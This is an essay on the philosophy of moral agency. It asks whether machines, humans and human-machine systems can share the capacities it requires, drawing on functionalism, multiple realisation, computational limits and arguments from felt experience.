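# Whether humans, machines and human-machine systems can share the capacities for moral agency

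## The capacities, the idea of realisation and the three kinds of system

A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and can be morally responsible for what it does. Ordinary adult humans are the standard case. A dog that steals a sausage acts on purpose, but hardly anyone thinks it deserves moral blame. Philosophers disagree about whether anything other than a human being could be a moral agent. Much of the disagreement is about whether moral capacities, the cognitive capacities that moral agency requires, can exist only in a human brain or also in a machine or in a person coupled to a device.

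One such capacity is noticing that another person is distressed and treating this as a reason to stop. An interviewer asking a witness about a car crash uses it when she sees the witness's hands begin to shake and stops asking questions. An AI agent, a program that carries out a task by itself over many steps, might conduct the same interview by voice and stop when the witness's answers falter. Another interviewer knows that distress is a reason to stop but is poor at reading faces, so he wears glasses whose software classifies expressions and shows him a warning. The questions stop in all three interviews, but this doesn't show that the same capacity is at work in each. In the third, it is unclear whether the capacity would belong to the man or to the man and the glasses together, as one human-machine system. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), an article in the philosophy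 journal *The Monist*, examines the related question of whether humans and artefacts such as robots can form collective agents that are themselves morally responsible.

### What moral agency requires

Authors use "moral agent" in several senses. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, collects some of them: a being whom others expect to meet the demands of morality, a being that acts competently in moral matters, and a being open to praise and blame. A being may be a moral agent in one of these senses but not another, so Semler defines a moral agent as a genuine source of moral action, which is roughly the definition given above. Authors also give different lists of the capacities that such a being needs.

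The philosopher Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, reports what he takes to be the general view, on which two capacities are each necessary and together sufficient. One is the capacity to choose one's acts freely. At the very least this means being the direct cause of one's own behaviour. If someone injects a man with a drug that makes him helplessly angry, the man has not freely chosen what he does in his rage. The other capacity is knowledge of right and wrong, and Himma breaks it down into four abilities:

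- an adequate understanding of moral concepts such as "wrong", "obligatory" and "permissible";
- a grasp of basic moral principles, for instance that it is wrong to harm people intentionally unless they have done something to warrant it;
- the ability to pick out the facts that make a principle relevant, such as the fact that the gun pointing at someone's head has a bullet in it;
- the ability to apply the principle correctly in clear cases.

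Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, restate Himma's view with a different emphasis. They put rational deliberation where Himma puts free choice, because they think the capacity to reach free decisions by deliberating is part of what makes an agent responsible. Himma makes the further claim that both capacities presuppose consciousness, which the list itself does not mention.

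Semler lists four capacities for moral agency: action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding. Action here means intentional action, which on the standard theory is behaviour caused in the right way by mental states such as beliefs, desires and intentions. Toddlers can act in this sense but lack moral concepts, so they are not moral agents. Having a concept takes more than producing the right word. Semler suggests that a being with moral concepts can at least tell moral norms from mere conventions and recombine its concepts freely, as someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary can also think that cats are cute and dogs are scary.

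Reasons-responsiveness, the ability to recognise reasons as reasons and to decide differently when the reasons differ, is the capacity closest to the interview example. Semler divides it into parts that are easy to overlook when one person does everything at once. First, an agent needs sensitivity, the ability to pick out the morally relevant features of a situation, such as the shaking hands in the interview. Second, it has to treat such a feature as a reason. In Semler's example, a man chooses between a quick way home that will injure a bystander and a slower way that will injure nobody. He might register the injury as morally relevant, but he recognises a reason only if the injury counts against the quick way in his deliberation. Third, the agent needs what Semler calls regulative control, which means that its decision follows the reasons and would have changed if they had. An interviewer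 who always stops after ten minutes lacks this control, even if he happens to stop just as the witness breaks down.

Semler also describes a person who knows that inflicting pain is a moral reason against an act but has difficulty identifying pain, for instance because he struggles to interpret facial expressions. This is the man with the glasses before he puts them on. He lacks sensitivity, at least to faces, and the software supplies that kind of information, while he still does the weighing and exercises the control himself.

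Moral understanding is more demanding. Someone might follow a moral rulebook, give each consideration its prescribed weight and act accordingly, with no idea why the rules are as they are. Semler borrows a test from the philosopher Alison Hills. A person who understands why an act is wrong can follow someone else's explanation, give one in her own words, draw the conclusion from the reasons and the reasons from the conclusion, and do the same in similar cases. An interviewer with this understanding could explain that she stopped because the account was not worth what it was putting the witness through, and she could work out for herself whether the same holds for a witness who is angry rather than frightened.

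The two lists overlap considerably. Both require intentional action, since Himma too holds that only an agent can be a moral agent, and both require moral concepts. Himma's ability to pick out the relevant facts is close to Semler's sensitivity, and his ability to apply principles covers some of what Semler means by recognising reasons. They differ on understanding, because Himma requires only correct application in clear cases, which a careful follower of the rulebook might manage. They also differ on freedom. Semler's regulative control concerns how decisions vary with reasons, whereas Himma's free choice concerns where behaviour comes from, so a machine could do well on one and badly on the other. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* argues along these lines that even robots with every capacity that moral agency requires would lack autonomy because of their history, and so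 would not be responsible.

Neither list includes motivation as a separate capacity, although an interviewer could see the distress, judge that it is a reason to stop, and still not be moved to stop. Semler treats this as an objection and answers that desires, which intentional action already involves, provide the motivation. That is a reasonable way to avoid adding a capacity, but it makes the account depend heavily on whether a machine can have desires.

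All of this concerns moral agency, which is different from moral status. A being has moral status if others can wrong it. In the interview, the witness's distress matters because she has moral status, and the interviewer needs moral agency because it is up to her whether to stop. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same distinction for language models: a moral agent acts for moral reasons and bears responsibility, while an entity has moral status if it can itself be harmed or otherwise deserves moral consideration. Formosa and colleagues give the example of a bear, which has moral status but not moral agency. A bear that steals food from campers deserves no blame, but torturing it for fun would be wrong because it can feel pain.

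Whether there could be moral agents without moral status is more contentious. The philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders dismissed the idea in 2004 as "utterly unrealistic". Formosa and colleagues think that a machine without consciousness might be a limited moral agent and still have no moral status. Even if they are wrong, evidence that a system can suffer is not evidence that it can treat someone else's suffering as a reason to act.

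### Realisation and multiple realisation

A system has its capacities because of its physical parts and processes. Philosophers call this relation realisation, and the parts and processes that realise a capacity in a given system are its realiser. For example, something is a mousetrap if it catches mice. A spring with a metal bar, a sheet of glue and a box with a door that drops can all do this, so they are different realisers of the same function. A red spring trap and a blue one are not different realisers in any interesting sense, because colour has nothing to do with catching mice.

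A capacity is multiply realised when it has relevantly different realisers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* entry traces the mousetrap example to Ned Block and Jerry Fodor, who used it in 1972 to suggest that mental states might be functional kinds of this sort. The entry also gives temperature as a natural example. In a gas, temperature is the mean kinetic energy of the molecules. In a solid, where a lattice confines the molecules to vibration, it is their mean maximal kinetic energy. Even a vacuum, which contains no molecules, can have a temperature. Water, the usual contrast, can be realised in only one way, because all water is H2O and all H2O is water.

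Memory, like temperature but unlike water, seems to be something that different physical structures can realise. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, humans have memories because of the hippocampus, bees have them because of their mushroom bodies, which are very different structures, and an implanted silicon chip might one day support memory without any neural tissue. The philosopher Hilary Putnam introduced this idea to the philosophy of mind in 1967, using pain and hunger as examples. Mammals, reptiles and molluscs all seem capable of pain, but their very different brains are unlikely to share one physical state that is present when, and only when, they feel it. Putnam concluded that pain is not identical with any single kind of brain state.

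Two systems share a capacity, in the sense used here, when they have states of the same kind. The string "1 1 2" contains three numerals but only two kinds of numeral. Similarly, two interviewers who notice distress have two separate mental states of one kind. If the AI agent shares their capacity, its state is also of that kind, although electronic circuits, rather than neurons, realise it. In the man with the glasses, a camera, some software and part of his brain might together realise the state. Semler uses the idea of realisation more loosely in calling moral understanding "multiply realizable", meaning that people can reach it by various mechanisms, of which emotional responses are only one. Even one person's brain can contain two such mechanisms. A machine could differ from a person in mechanism, in material or in both.

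Whether a capacity is multiply realised depends largely on what counts as "relevantly different" and "the same". The Stanford entry describes the realisation relation itself as contentious in metaphysics. Critics also doubt that multiple realisation is as common as its defenders suppose, partly because the answer changes with how finely one describes the capacity.

### Could be, is, and could anyone tell

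People often confuse three claims about moral capacities: that something other than an unaided human could have them, that some existing system does have them, and that an observer could tell. A case in Semler's (2025) doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency*, helps to distinguish them. An extraterrestrial called TJ lands on Earth, speaks English and interacts with people. Scientists cannot yet work out how TJ functions internally, and a group of philosophers must decide whether TJ is a moral agent. They need a theory of moral agency, then a way to test for the capacities. They also need to know whether TJ in fact has those capacities, which a test might get wrong.

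Semler then supposes that TJ's behaviour meets every condition, but someone later discovers that TJ's brain is made of gummy worms, or of tiny people in a control room. A philosopher who then changes her verdict might hold that gummy worms could never realise a moral capacity, or only that behaviour was poor evidence of one. An argument against one of these positions may not refute the other.

The claim about possibility needs the least support, because a single possible case of memory in another material is enough to refute someone who identifies memory with one kind of brain process. The Stanford entry notes that metaphysicians have for this reason concentrated on multiple realisability, which concerns what is possible, while philosophers guided by the brain sciences look for multiple realisation in creatures that actually exist. The two questions can have different answers. Semler's thesis,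 for example, concludes that AI systems can be moral agents in principle, but that the systems existing in January 2025 were not, because they lacked the mental states that intentional action requires.

Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that large language models are not moral agents, because a probabilistic mapping from inputs to outputs, learned from data, fully describes how they operate. On this view, their outputs have only borrowed meaning, and the models do not hold them as commitments of their own. If the argument succeeds, it applies to any system that works the same way, however well it performs, whereas a verdict like Semler's could change with the next system.

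We cannot directly observe whether a machine has the relevant mental states, but we cannot directly observe other people's mental states either. *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* (Behdadi and Munthe, 2020) describes a proposal by the philosopher Linda Johansson that starts from this point. She proposes that we treat anything that shows the observable features that usually signal the relevant capacities as if it had them. This may be a sensible rule for dealing with the AI interviewer, but it does not settle whether the interviewer treats distress as a reason. On the most cautious reading that Behdadi and Munthe offer, Johansson does not intend it to.

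### Ienca's statement of the problem

In *Cognitive Technology and Human-Machine Interaction*, the philosopher Marcello Ienca (2017) points out that neither machine ethics nor cyborg ethics had worked out which theory of cognition best explains the cognitive capacities that moral status requires. Machine ethics, which deals with the behaviour of artificially intelligent systems, had long debated whether such systems have these capacities. Cyborg ethics, which deals with human-machine hybrids, had discussed the ethical consequences of integrating people with machines. Both fields had focused mostly on normative and applied questions, such as where the use of these systems is permissible. Ienca proposes explaining the capacities through the extended mind, the idea that a person's cognition can reach into things outside the body.

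Ienca writes about moral status, but he also speaks of explaining "competent actions", and the problem applies to moral agency with little change. The problem remained three years later, when Behdadi and Munthe reviewed the debate on artificial moral agents and found the key concepts so confused that it was unclear whether the opponents were addressing the same question.

Suppose that, in the interviews, the AI agent can also see the witness, and that it and the glasses use the same program to classify expressions. A machine ethicist will ask whether the program's output, together with what the agent does with it, amounts to noticing distress. Someone who studies hybrids may treat the same output in the glasses as a signal that a man reads, much as he would read a thermometer. Perhaps both are right, and the program is part of a mind in the agent and an instrument in the glasses. But neither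 can explain the difference without the missing theory of cognition, which would have to cover both cases.

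## The view that functional organisation is enough

Functionalism, a theory of cognition that philosophers developed in the 1960s, could cover both the AI interviewer and the man with the glasses. Functionalists define mental states by their causal role: what causes them, how they affect other states, and what behaviour they lead to. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, pain is whatever state is caused by tissue damage and causes the belief that one is in pain, the desire for relief, and crying out. Noticing someone's distress would be the state that trembling hands or a faltering voice produces and that leads an interviewer to consider stopping. If an electronic state in a machine plays this role, functionalists conclude that the machine notices distress in the same sense as a person does.

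### Putnam's argument from different brains

The classic statement of this view is Putnam's *The nature of mental states* (1975), first published in 1967. Putnam doubts that mammals, reptiles and molluscs share one physical state for pain, as the brain-state theory requires. The theory also requires a law of nature guaranteeing that any extraterrestrials that feel pain have that same state. And since the theory covers every psychological state, it is false if even one such state is shared by two species but physically different in each. Putnam thinks it overwhelmingly probable that we can find an example, perhaps hunger in mammals and octopuses.

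He admits that he might be wrong. Octopuses and mammals have almost identical eyes that evolved from different kinds of cells, so evolution might also have arrived at one physical basis for pain. He therefore claims only that his view is likely.

Putnam proposes instead that pain is a functional state of the whole organism. He models an organism as a probabilistic automaton, a device with a set of possible states and a table of probabilities. For each combination of state and sensory input, the table gives the probability of each next state and each movement. It identifies a state only by its place in this pattern, without specifying whether the state consists of neurons or something else. A creature that can feel pain must have a table of the right kind. It probably must have preferences and learn from experience, and it needs sensors that normally signal damage and whose signals it strongly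 prefers not to receive.

Putnam expects different species to share such patterns because of how we classify animals. We call an animal thirsty only if it tries to drink and stops when it has had enough, so any animals we call thirsty will seem to have at least a roughly similar organisation, though their chemistry could differ widely. Thirst is still not the same thing as a tendency to drink, because the functional state has to explain the behaviour from which we infer it. Putnam compares this to heat. People can tell that something is hot without measuring the motion of its molecules, even though heat is that motion and the motion explains the signs they go by.

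The Stanford entry notes that Putnam's argument against brain-state theories is deductively valid, but that the step from there to functionalism is not. Hungry animals might share something other than functional organisation, such as a living body to maintain. Putnam's actual examples all have nervous systems, so they make it plausible that differently built brains can share a state, but they are weaker evidence about silicon.

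One of Putnam's conditions is that nothing capable of pain has parts that separately have the right kind of organisation. He includes it to prevent a swarm of bees from counting as a single creature in pain. If a similar condition held for moral capacities, a person who can notice distress unaided and a device that also notices it could never together form a larger system with that capacity. The condition might not rule out the man with the glasses, since he cannot read faces on his own.

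### From different brains to any material

To extend the argument to computers, functionalists need a reason to think that the material makes no difference. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini offers one for computation, which he considers medium-independent, meaning that one can specify it fully without mentioning any particular physical material. This is a stronger property than multiple realisability. Mousetraps can work in many ways, but they all have to deal with mice, so a description of what they do has to mention a particular kind of physical thing. Adding two binary numbers requires only parts that can be in two distinguishable states and that affect one another according to the right rule, so voltages, gears or beads would all work.

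The interviewer's capacity seems to be only partly medium-independent. It has to detect signs of distress in a human being and lead to the questions stopping, and both involve particular physical things. What happens in between could be medium-independent if it is computation, but not every process in an organism is computation. Digestion, for example, has to break down food. Critics of functionalism can accept everything Piccinini says about computation and still deny that weighing a reason is a computation.

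Davenport (2014), in *Moral Mechanisms*, makes the argument conditional on computationalism, roughly the thesis that cognition is computation. On his account, agents maintain models of their surroundings and use them to predict the results of their actions. He defines such a model as an implementation-independent specification of a causal system. If computationalism is true, equivalent cognitive systems can exist in any medium, so morality cannot be restricted to human beings. Anyone who wants to restrict it has to find something in human biology that morality requires, and finding it would refute computationalism.

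Davenport looks for such a thing and concludes that there is none. He agrees, for instance, that a sophisticated agent needs something like pain as a warning, but he thinks a robot could have an equivalent. He also mentions people born unable to feel pain, who often break bones without noticing and reach adulthood only if their families watch over them closely. Davenport takes these cases to confirm that agents need pain-like mechanisms and that the mechanisms need not be biological. The cases support the first claim but not the second, because the care that makes up for the missing pain comes from other people, who are biological too.

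Davenport's conclusion also depends on an undemanding idea of morality. He thinks moral behaviour is concerned solely with social well-being, and he is inclined to include a guard dog that risks injury to fight off intruders. A machine might be moral in this sense without being able to act for moral reasons. His conditional claim is still useful for a stricter sense that requires this ability: if the capacities for moral agency are computational, no material rules them out.

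### Moral capacities without felt experience

Davenport leaves open whether a robot would feel anything, but Semler supposes that it would not. In her thought experiment, computer scientists recruit philosophers to help build a robot that is a moral agent. They can give it any sophisticated capacity except phenomenal consciousness, which is felt experience, such as the feeling of pain. The robot may still have access consciousness, meaning that information in one part of the system is available for memory and reasoning elsewhere. Semler thinks that moral agency clearly requires access consciousness. She then argues that the robot could have each of her four capacities.

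Intentional action requires beliefs, desires and intentions, and Semler argues that these need not involve any feeling. Someone can believe that Switzerland is a country, and so take her passport to Zurich, without there being anything it is like to hold that belief. A teacher can want a marker for the whiteboard without feeling a craving for it. Some philosophers tie desire to pleasure, but Semler replies that if satisfying a desire causes pleasure, the pleasure is an effect of satisfying the desire and cannot be the desire itself. An intention, similarly, is more like a plan than a feeling.

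Moral concepts look harder, because they include the concept of pain. Semler distinguishes the concept we apply to our own pain from the one we apply to other people's. A being that had never felt pain could still know that those who feel it want it to stop, that causing it is bad, and how it changes what people do. Semler thinks this is enough for the being to know its obligations. The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno compares a being without moral emotions to a blind person who identifies colours with a device that measures light frequency. He argues that such a person cannot fully grasp how colours are connected with moods. Semler answers that the blind person can learn that blue calms people, and even why, and that it would be odd to say this person has no concept of red at all.

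Semler considers three parts of reasons-responsiveness. The first is identifying what is morally relevant, which people do in several ways: an interviewer may see that a witness is in pain, or a colleague may tell her. Semler argues that an agent has to obtain this information but can do so by any means. A robot could also treat the information as a reason. If it believes that helping a stranger is right, wants to do what is right, and helps for that reason, it has acted for a moral reason. The third part is regulative control. Humans often feel the pull of the reasons that guide their decisions, but Semler points out that we also decide against our feelings, or when our feelings pull equally in both directions.

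Semler uses Hills's test for moral understanding, which lists six abilities: following an explanation, giving one, and inferring the conclusion from the reasons and the reasons from the conclusion, both in the case at hand and in similar ones. These are abilities to reason and to apply concepts to new situations, and none of them involves feeling. Semler adds that moral understanding always goes beyond one's own experience. People understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer even though they have no idea what its suffering is like, and someone who has never been a refugee can understand why it matters that another person is one.

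Semler acknowledges that all the people in her examples are conscious, even if they lack a particular experience, and that their understanding may depend on some minimum of feeling. No existing being has moral understanding without any consciousness, so she describes her claim that there could be one as partly speculative. Her bolder conclusion is that the robot would be a moral agent. Her more cautious one is that the burden of proof has shifted to those who think consciousness is necessary, who must now say which capacity requires it and why.

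The cautious reading is easier to defend, because the same gap affects Semler's argument about action. The teacher's desire for a marker may involve no feeling, but the teacher herself has feelings, so the example shows only that a conscious being can have an unfelt desire. A being with no feelings at all might still be unable to have desires. Semler says she is discussing the capacity for moral agency, not its exercise on particular occasions, but examples like this are about particular occasions.

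A functionalist could also disagree with Semler, hold that moral agency requires consciousness, and still think that machines can be moral agents. Putnam claimed in 1967 that pain is a functional state. If he was right, a machine with the right organisation would feel pain, so a consciousness requirement would not exclude it. Semler's argument is for people who doubt Putnam's claim.

### Learning moral patterns from data

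Semler does not say how to build her robot. Howard and Muntean (2017), in *Artificial Moral Cognition*, propose a design based on "moral dispositional functionalism". A disposition is a standing tendency, such as honesty. Howard and Muntean think that an artificial agent should acquire such tendencies by learning from examples, as people acquire skills, rather than by being programmed with moral rules. Their system learns from data on past human behaviour to sort that behaviour into moral categories. It combines neural networks with evolutionary computation, which generates many candidate solutions, keeps the better ones and varies them.

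Howard and Muntean illustrate the model with an example based on Garrett Hardin's lifeboat, which has too few places for everyone who needs one. In a more developed version, part of the input can indicate that somebody is taking a bribe or has a personal interest in saving a particular passenger. They point out that these human intentions are input data with no special status and do not correspond to any internal function of the system. The system therefore processes information about intentions without necessarily having any of its own.

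Howard and Muntean also cite earlier experiments by the philosopher Marcello Guarini, who trained neural networks on short descriptions of one person killing another in various circumstances. The networks could then classify new cases. This resembles one of Hills's six abilities, drawing a conclusion about a similar case from its facts. But a classification does not include an explanation, and most of the other abilities involve explaining. Howard and Muntean want their system to justify its actions by reconstructing its decisions, though they accept that this may be a rationalisation after the fact.

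By Semler's standards, this is a design for sensitivity and perhaps for some moral concepts. To treat a bribe as a reason against an act, the system would need to sort it into the right category and also have aims that the category could count for or against. Functionalists can say that such aims are just more organisation, which an engineer could add.

### The objection that implementation is cheap

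All these arguments assume that there is a fact about which organisation a physical thing has. Putnam later doubted this. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), by which time he had turned against functionalism, he set out to prove that every ordinary physical system realises every finite automaton. A finite automaton has a limited number of states and rules for passing from one to the next. If Putnam were right, and realising a suitable automaton were enough for a moral capacity, a rock would have that capacity.

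Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, reconstructs the proof. Putnam's example is an automaton with no inputs that alternates between two states, A and B. He argues that a rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because it is always exposed to changing gravity and radiation from outside. We can therefore divide the rock's states between 12:00 and 12:07 into seven stages, s1 to s7, which do not overlap. We then define "a" as being in s1, s3, s5 or s7, and "b" as being in s2, s4 or s6.

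| Minute beginning | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage of the rock | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | s5 | s6 | s7 |
| Label | a | b | a | b | a | b | a |
| State of the automaton | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |

Under this labelling, the rock alternates between a and b just as the automaton alternates between A and B. The same method works for any other automaton without inputs, because we can label the stages of the rock to match the order in which the automaton passes through its states.

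An interviewer has inputs, and Putnam makes a weaker claim about automata with inputs and outputs. A rock does not realise an interviewer's organisation, because it does not behave like an interviewer. But any system with the right inputs and outputs would realise every automaton with those inputs and outputs. This result would be more damaging for moral capacities, because an AI agent that stopped its questions whenever a good interviewer would stop them would automatically have her organisation. Functionalism would then amount to behaviourism, which Putnam had rejected in 1967.

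Chalmers replies that Putnam has only matched a record of what the automaton does on one occasion. A system implements the automaton only if it would go from state a to state b however it came to be in a. If the rock's surroundings had been slightly different after 12:01, the rock might have ended up in a state with no label. Many automata also have rules that a particular run never uses, and nothing in the rock corresponds to these.

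This requirement is too weak on its own, as Chalmers shows by repairing Putnam's proof. Suppose a system contains a clock, which reliably passes through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. With the dial at 1, successive clock states can stand for the states the automaton passes through from one starting point. With the dial at 2, they can stand for a run that starts from a state the first run left out, and so on until every state of the automaton is represented. All the required transitions would then hold, including those that never happen. Chalmers concludes that automata without inputs have too little structure to describe a mind.

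Adding inputs helps, but a similar trick works if the system records every input. Chalmers describes a machine that outputs zero whatever number it receives. With such a record and a dial, it would count as implementing a second machine that works out whether each number is prime and outputs zero either way.

His solution uses "combinatorial-state automata", in which each state is a list of values, one for each component, and rules specify how each component's next value depends on the previous values and the inputs. A physical system implements such an automaton only if each component corresponds to a separate region of the system and the transitions hold for every combination of values. In an interviewer, one component might register distress, another might register how important the testimony is, and a third might control whether to ask the next question. If the first had a different value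 and the others stayed the same, the third would have to change as the rules require. Relabelling a rock cannot produce such dependencies. The requirement also distinguishes organisation from behaviour, because two systems can give the same responses while their parts interact differently.

Chalmers mentions several problems with his definition that he has not solved. A system could still in principle satisfy it trivially if every component stored the complete previous state of all the others. A system with three components would then triple in size at every step and be about 5 × 10^47 times larger after a hundred steps, so nothing like it could exist in practice. Chalmers still thinks the definition should exclude it, perhaps by requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition, but he does not work this out. His definition may also exclude too much. In a computer with virtual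 memory, the same item of data can be in different places at different times, so it has no region of its own.

Researchers also disagree about whether transitions that never happen can matter. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop 2002) defends a weaker version of Putnam's claim, which is that over a limited period every open system implements the trace of an automaton as it runs a program. Chalmers also mentions an argument by the philosopher Tim Maudlin that blocking a connection not currently in use would change what a system would do in other circumstances, but that it is hard to believe this could extinguish a conscious experience. The argument has much less force against reasons-responsiveness, because this capacity depends partly on what an agent would have done in other circumstances, as the interviewer who always stops after ten minutes illustrates. Moral philosophers therefore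 already have reason to accept Chalmers's requirement.

His largest reservation is that this is the easy half of the problem. He has explained what it takes to have a given organisation, but not shown that minds arise from organisation, or that automata with discrete states can capture the organisation that matters.

### Limits that apply to humans and machines alike

If moral reasoning is computation, then mathematical limits on computation apply to it whatever it runs on. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) examines these limits for a range of ethical problems. Computer scientists measure the difficulty of a problem by how the number of steps needed to solve it grows with the size of the input, n. They usually call a problem tractable if this number grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, and intractable if it grows faster, for example as 2ⁿ.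 The distinction hardly depends on the machine. According to a widely accepted thesis, if one reasonable kind of computer solves a problem in t steps, any other reasonable kind needs at most tᶜ steps, where c is a constant.

Stenseke introduces the idea with a salad bar, but the example could equally be an interview. An interviewer has 30 possible questions and wants to ask the set that does the most good overall. She cannot judge the questions one at a time, because a question that is harmless alone may be cruel after another. There are 2³⁰ − 1 possible sets, more than a billion, and considering one per second would take about 34 years. Faster hardware would not solve the problem as the number of questions grows, since with 80 questions, a machine that considered a billion sets per second would need about 38 million years.

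Other parts of moral reasoning are hard too. Assuming some standard conjectures, calculating probabilities in a network of causes is intractable in general, whether exactly or approximately. No algorithm can solve the general planning problem for an agent that sees only part of its surroundings and plans without a time limit. Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible and that developers should aim for the best result that limited resources allow.

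Learning from data, which Howard and Muntean prefer to rules, has limits of its own. Stenseke gives a formula for the number n of labelled examples that a learner needs in order to choose reliably from a finite set H of candidate rules:

n = (1/ε) ln(|H|/δ)

Here |H| is the number of candidates, ε is the acceptable error rate, and δ is the acceptable risk of learning a rule that exceeds it. With a million candidates, an error rate of 5 per cent and a risk of 1 per cent, about 370 examples are enough. But the formula applies only once somebody has narrowed down the candidates, and finding the right one among them may itself be intractable. Stenseke thinks the deeper problem is to justify the assumptions used to narrow them down, since these are partly moral. Human learners also need such assumptions.

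Stenseke's Moral Tractability Thesis is that human moral cognition is subject to the same kind of limit, but he says that any consequences for human morality rest on speculative assumptions, because nobody knows which problems people solve or how. People may rely on emotions and habits instead of searching through the options. The results also describe the worst case, and many problems that are intractable in general are manageable when some part of the input is small.

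Even so, the limits do not count against machines in particular. Humans cannot find the best of a billion options either, and we still regard them as moral agents. Himma's list only requires an agent to apply moral principles correctly in clear cases. The limits do affect blame, however. As Stenseke points out, an agent that does harm because it lacked the time or memory to work out the consequences may not have acted wrongly in the same way as one that could easily have worked them out.

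Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, argues that another mathematical result excludes machines but not humans. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Passamonti applies this result, known as the halting problem, to machines that infer their moral principles from data. In his example, civilians gather beside an enemy base after a military drone has locked on to it, and the drone has to decide again whether to strike. If its computation never ends, it will carry out the strike without having decided to. No checking program can guarantee in advance that such a machine will always reach a decision, whereas a human operator, according to Passamonti, would always decide. He concludes that these machines cannot be moral agents.

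Turing's result is too weak to support this argument. It shows that no single method can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. Programmers can still prove whether many particular programs will stop, and they can write programs that are certain to. An engineer could give the drone ten seconds to reconsider and make it abort the mission if it has no answer by then. Aborting by default might not be a moral judgement on that occasion, but a human operator who runs out of time also has to fall back on a rule. A machine may also reach a decision even when nobody can predict whether it will.

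Passamonti gives no argument for his claim that a human operator would always reach a decision, and the claim is doubtful because people sometimes freeze in emergencies. If human moral reasoning is computation, Turing's result about the halting problem applies to the operator as much as to the drone. If it is not computation, humans and machines do differ, but Passamonti would need a separate argument for that difference because the halting problem does not establish it.

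## The view that feeling, a living body or a human upbringing is needed

Other philosophers give separate arguments that humans and machines differ. Some hold that moral agency requires felt experience. Others think it requires life, a body with needs, or a human upbringing. A machine could meet one of these requirements and fail the rest. For instance, a robot that had to protect its own fragile parts would have needs of a kind, but it would not be alive and might feel nothing.

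### Felt experience

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves like one, but has no experiences. Philosophers use zombies to argue that consciousness is something beyond the physical world. Véliz (2021) applies the idea to ethics in *Moral zombies*. Her moral zombies give to charity and protect vulnerable people, and they also insult and betray, but they never feel empathy, guilt or pain. She accepts that we can imagine such creatures but argues that we cannot coherently think of them as moral agents. In her view, algorithms are partial versions of moral zombies, because they take over some of our tasks, such as choosing whom to hire, without feeling anything.

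Her argument has roughly this form:

1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons, because otherwise it could not deserve praise or blame.
2. A being acts for a moral reason only if something matters to it, which means that it values something.
3. Only a being that can feel pleasure and pain can value anything.
4. Moral zombies and algorithms cannot feel pleasure or pain.
5. Therefore, moral zombies and algorithms are not moral agents.

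Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. In one of Véliz's examples, a robot sees someone struggling with heavy shopping and offers to carry it. She thinks the person's difficulty is only an instruction for the robot and cannot be a reason, since the robot has no desire to help and no idea what aching arms feel like. She has a similar doubt about a moral zombie that steps off a woman's foot when she complains that it hurts. The zombie does the right thing, but if it has never felt pain, it is unclear whether it is responding to the woman's reason.

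The argument is mainly about one part of reasons-responsiveness, treating a feature of the situation as a reason. A moral zombie has the other parts, because by definition it reacts to the same signs of distress as a person and would have acted differently without them. Véliz also denies that it has moral understanding, because she thinks understanding what it means to inflict pain requires having felt pain.

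Some of Véliz's examples concern control instead. She writes that a killer robot cannot become a pacifist, and that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, only reprogram it. This description of behaviour is out of date, since people now often change what an AI agent does by arguing with it in ordinary language. Véliz could reply that the agent does not feel the force of the argument, but this reply again depends on the third premise.

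She supports that premise with David Hume's view that beliefs never move us to act without passions. When we consider hurting someone, remembering what pain is like may make us flinch, which moves us to do something else. But Hume's view implies at most that a moral agent needs desires. Showing that the agent must feel them requires a further argument, and Semler points out that present-day followers of Hume usually define a desire by its role, together with belief, in producing action.

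Véliz concedes that people do not have to have experienced every kind of pain, since someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. This concession causes more difficulty. If such a person can infer what labour is like from pains he has felt and from what he has seen and heard, defenders of the third premise have to explain why a being that has never felt pain could not infer enough about it to act well. Their best answer may be that inference can supply facts about pain but not the sense that pain is bad. The argument would then depend on a claim about valuing, not one about understanding.

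Himma thinks moral agency requires consciousness in general, whereas Véliz thinks it requires the capacity for pleasure and pain. Himma holds that deliberation and moral understanding both presuppose consciousness. One of his reasons is that praise, reward, censure and punishment are rational only as responses to a being that can experience states such as pride and shame. Véliz says that locking a robot in a cell would be mere theatre, because losing one's freedom is a punishment only for a being that values it. These are good reasons for not punishing machines but weaker reasons for thinking that machines cannot deliberate, because a being might weigh reasons well and be indifferent to how we react. Semler thinks that an unfeeling agent could deserve praise even if praise could not make it happy.

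Raffaele Rodogno, a neo-sentimentalist, explains moral concepts through the emotions that are appropriate to what they describe. On this approach, judging an act wrong is roughly judging that guilt or anger about it would be warranted. Rodogno holds that visual experience is part of the concept of red, so the blind person with the light meter in his example cannot fully grasp that concept. He argues that moral emotions are part of the concept of wrongness in the same way.

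Rodogno says that using the concept correctly requires mastering when to attribute certain emotions. This might mean knowing when an emotion such as anger is warranted, or being able to feel it. Knowing when an emotion is warranted does not obviously require being able to feel it, since people who are never jealous can often tell when somebody else has grounds for jealousy. Rodogno needs the further claim that nobody can learn the norms for an emotion without feeling it.

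Véliz also worries that if we treat algorithms as moral agents, the people who design, commission and supervise them may escape blame for the harm the algorithms cause. This is a serious concern about how we assign responsibility, but it is not a reason to think machines lack moral capacities. Employees have moral capacities, and their employers can still share the blame for what they do.

### Life, and the difference between simulating and having

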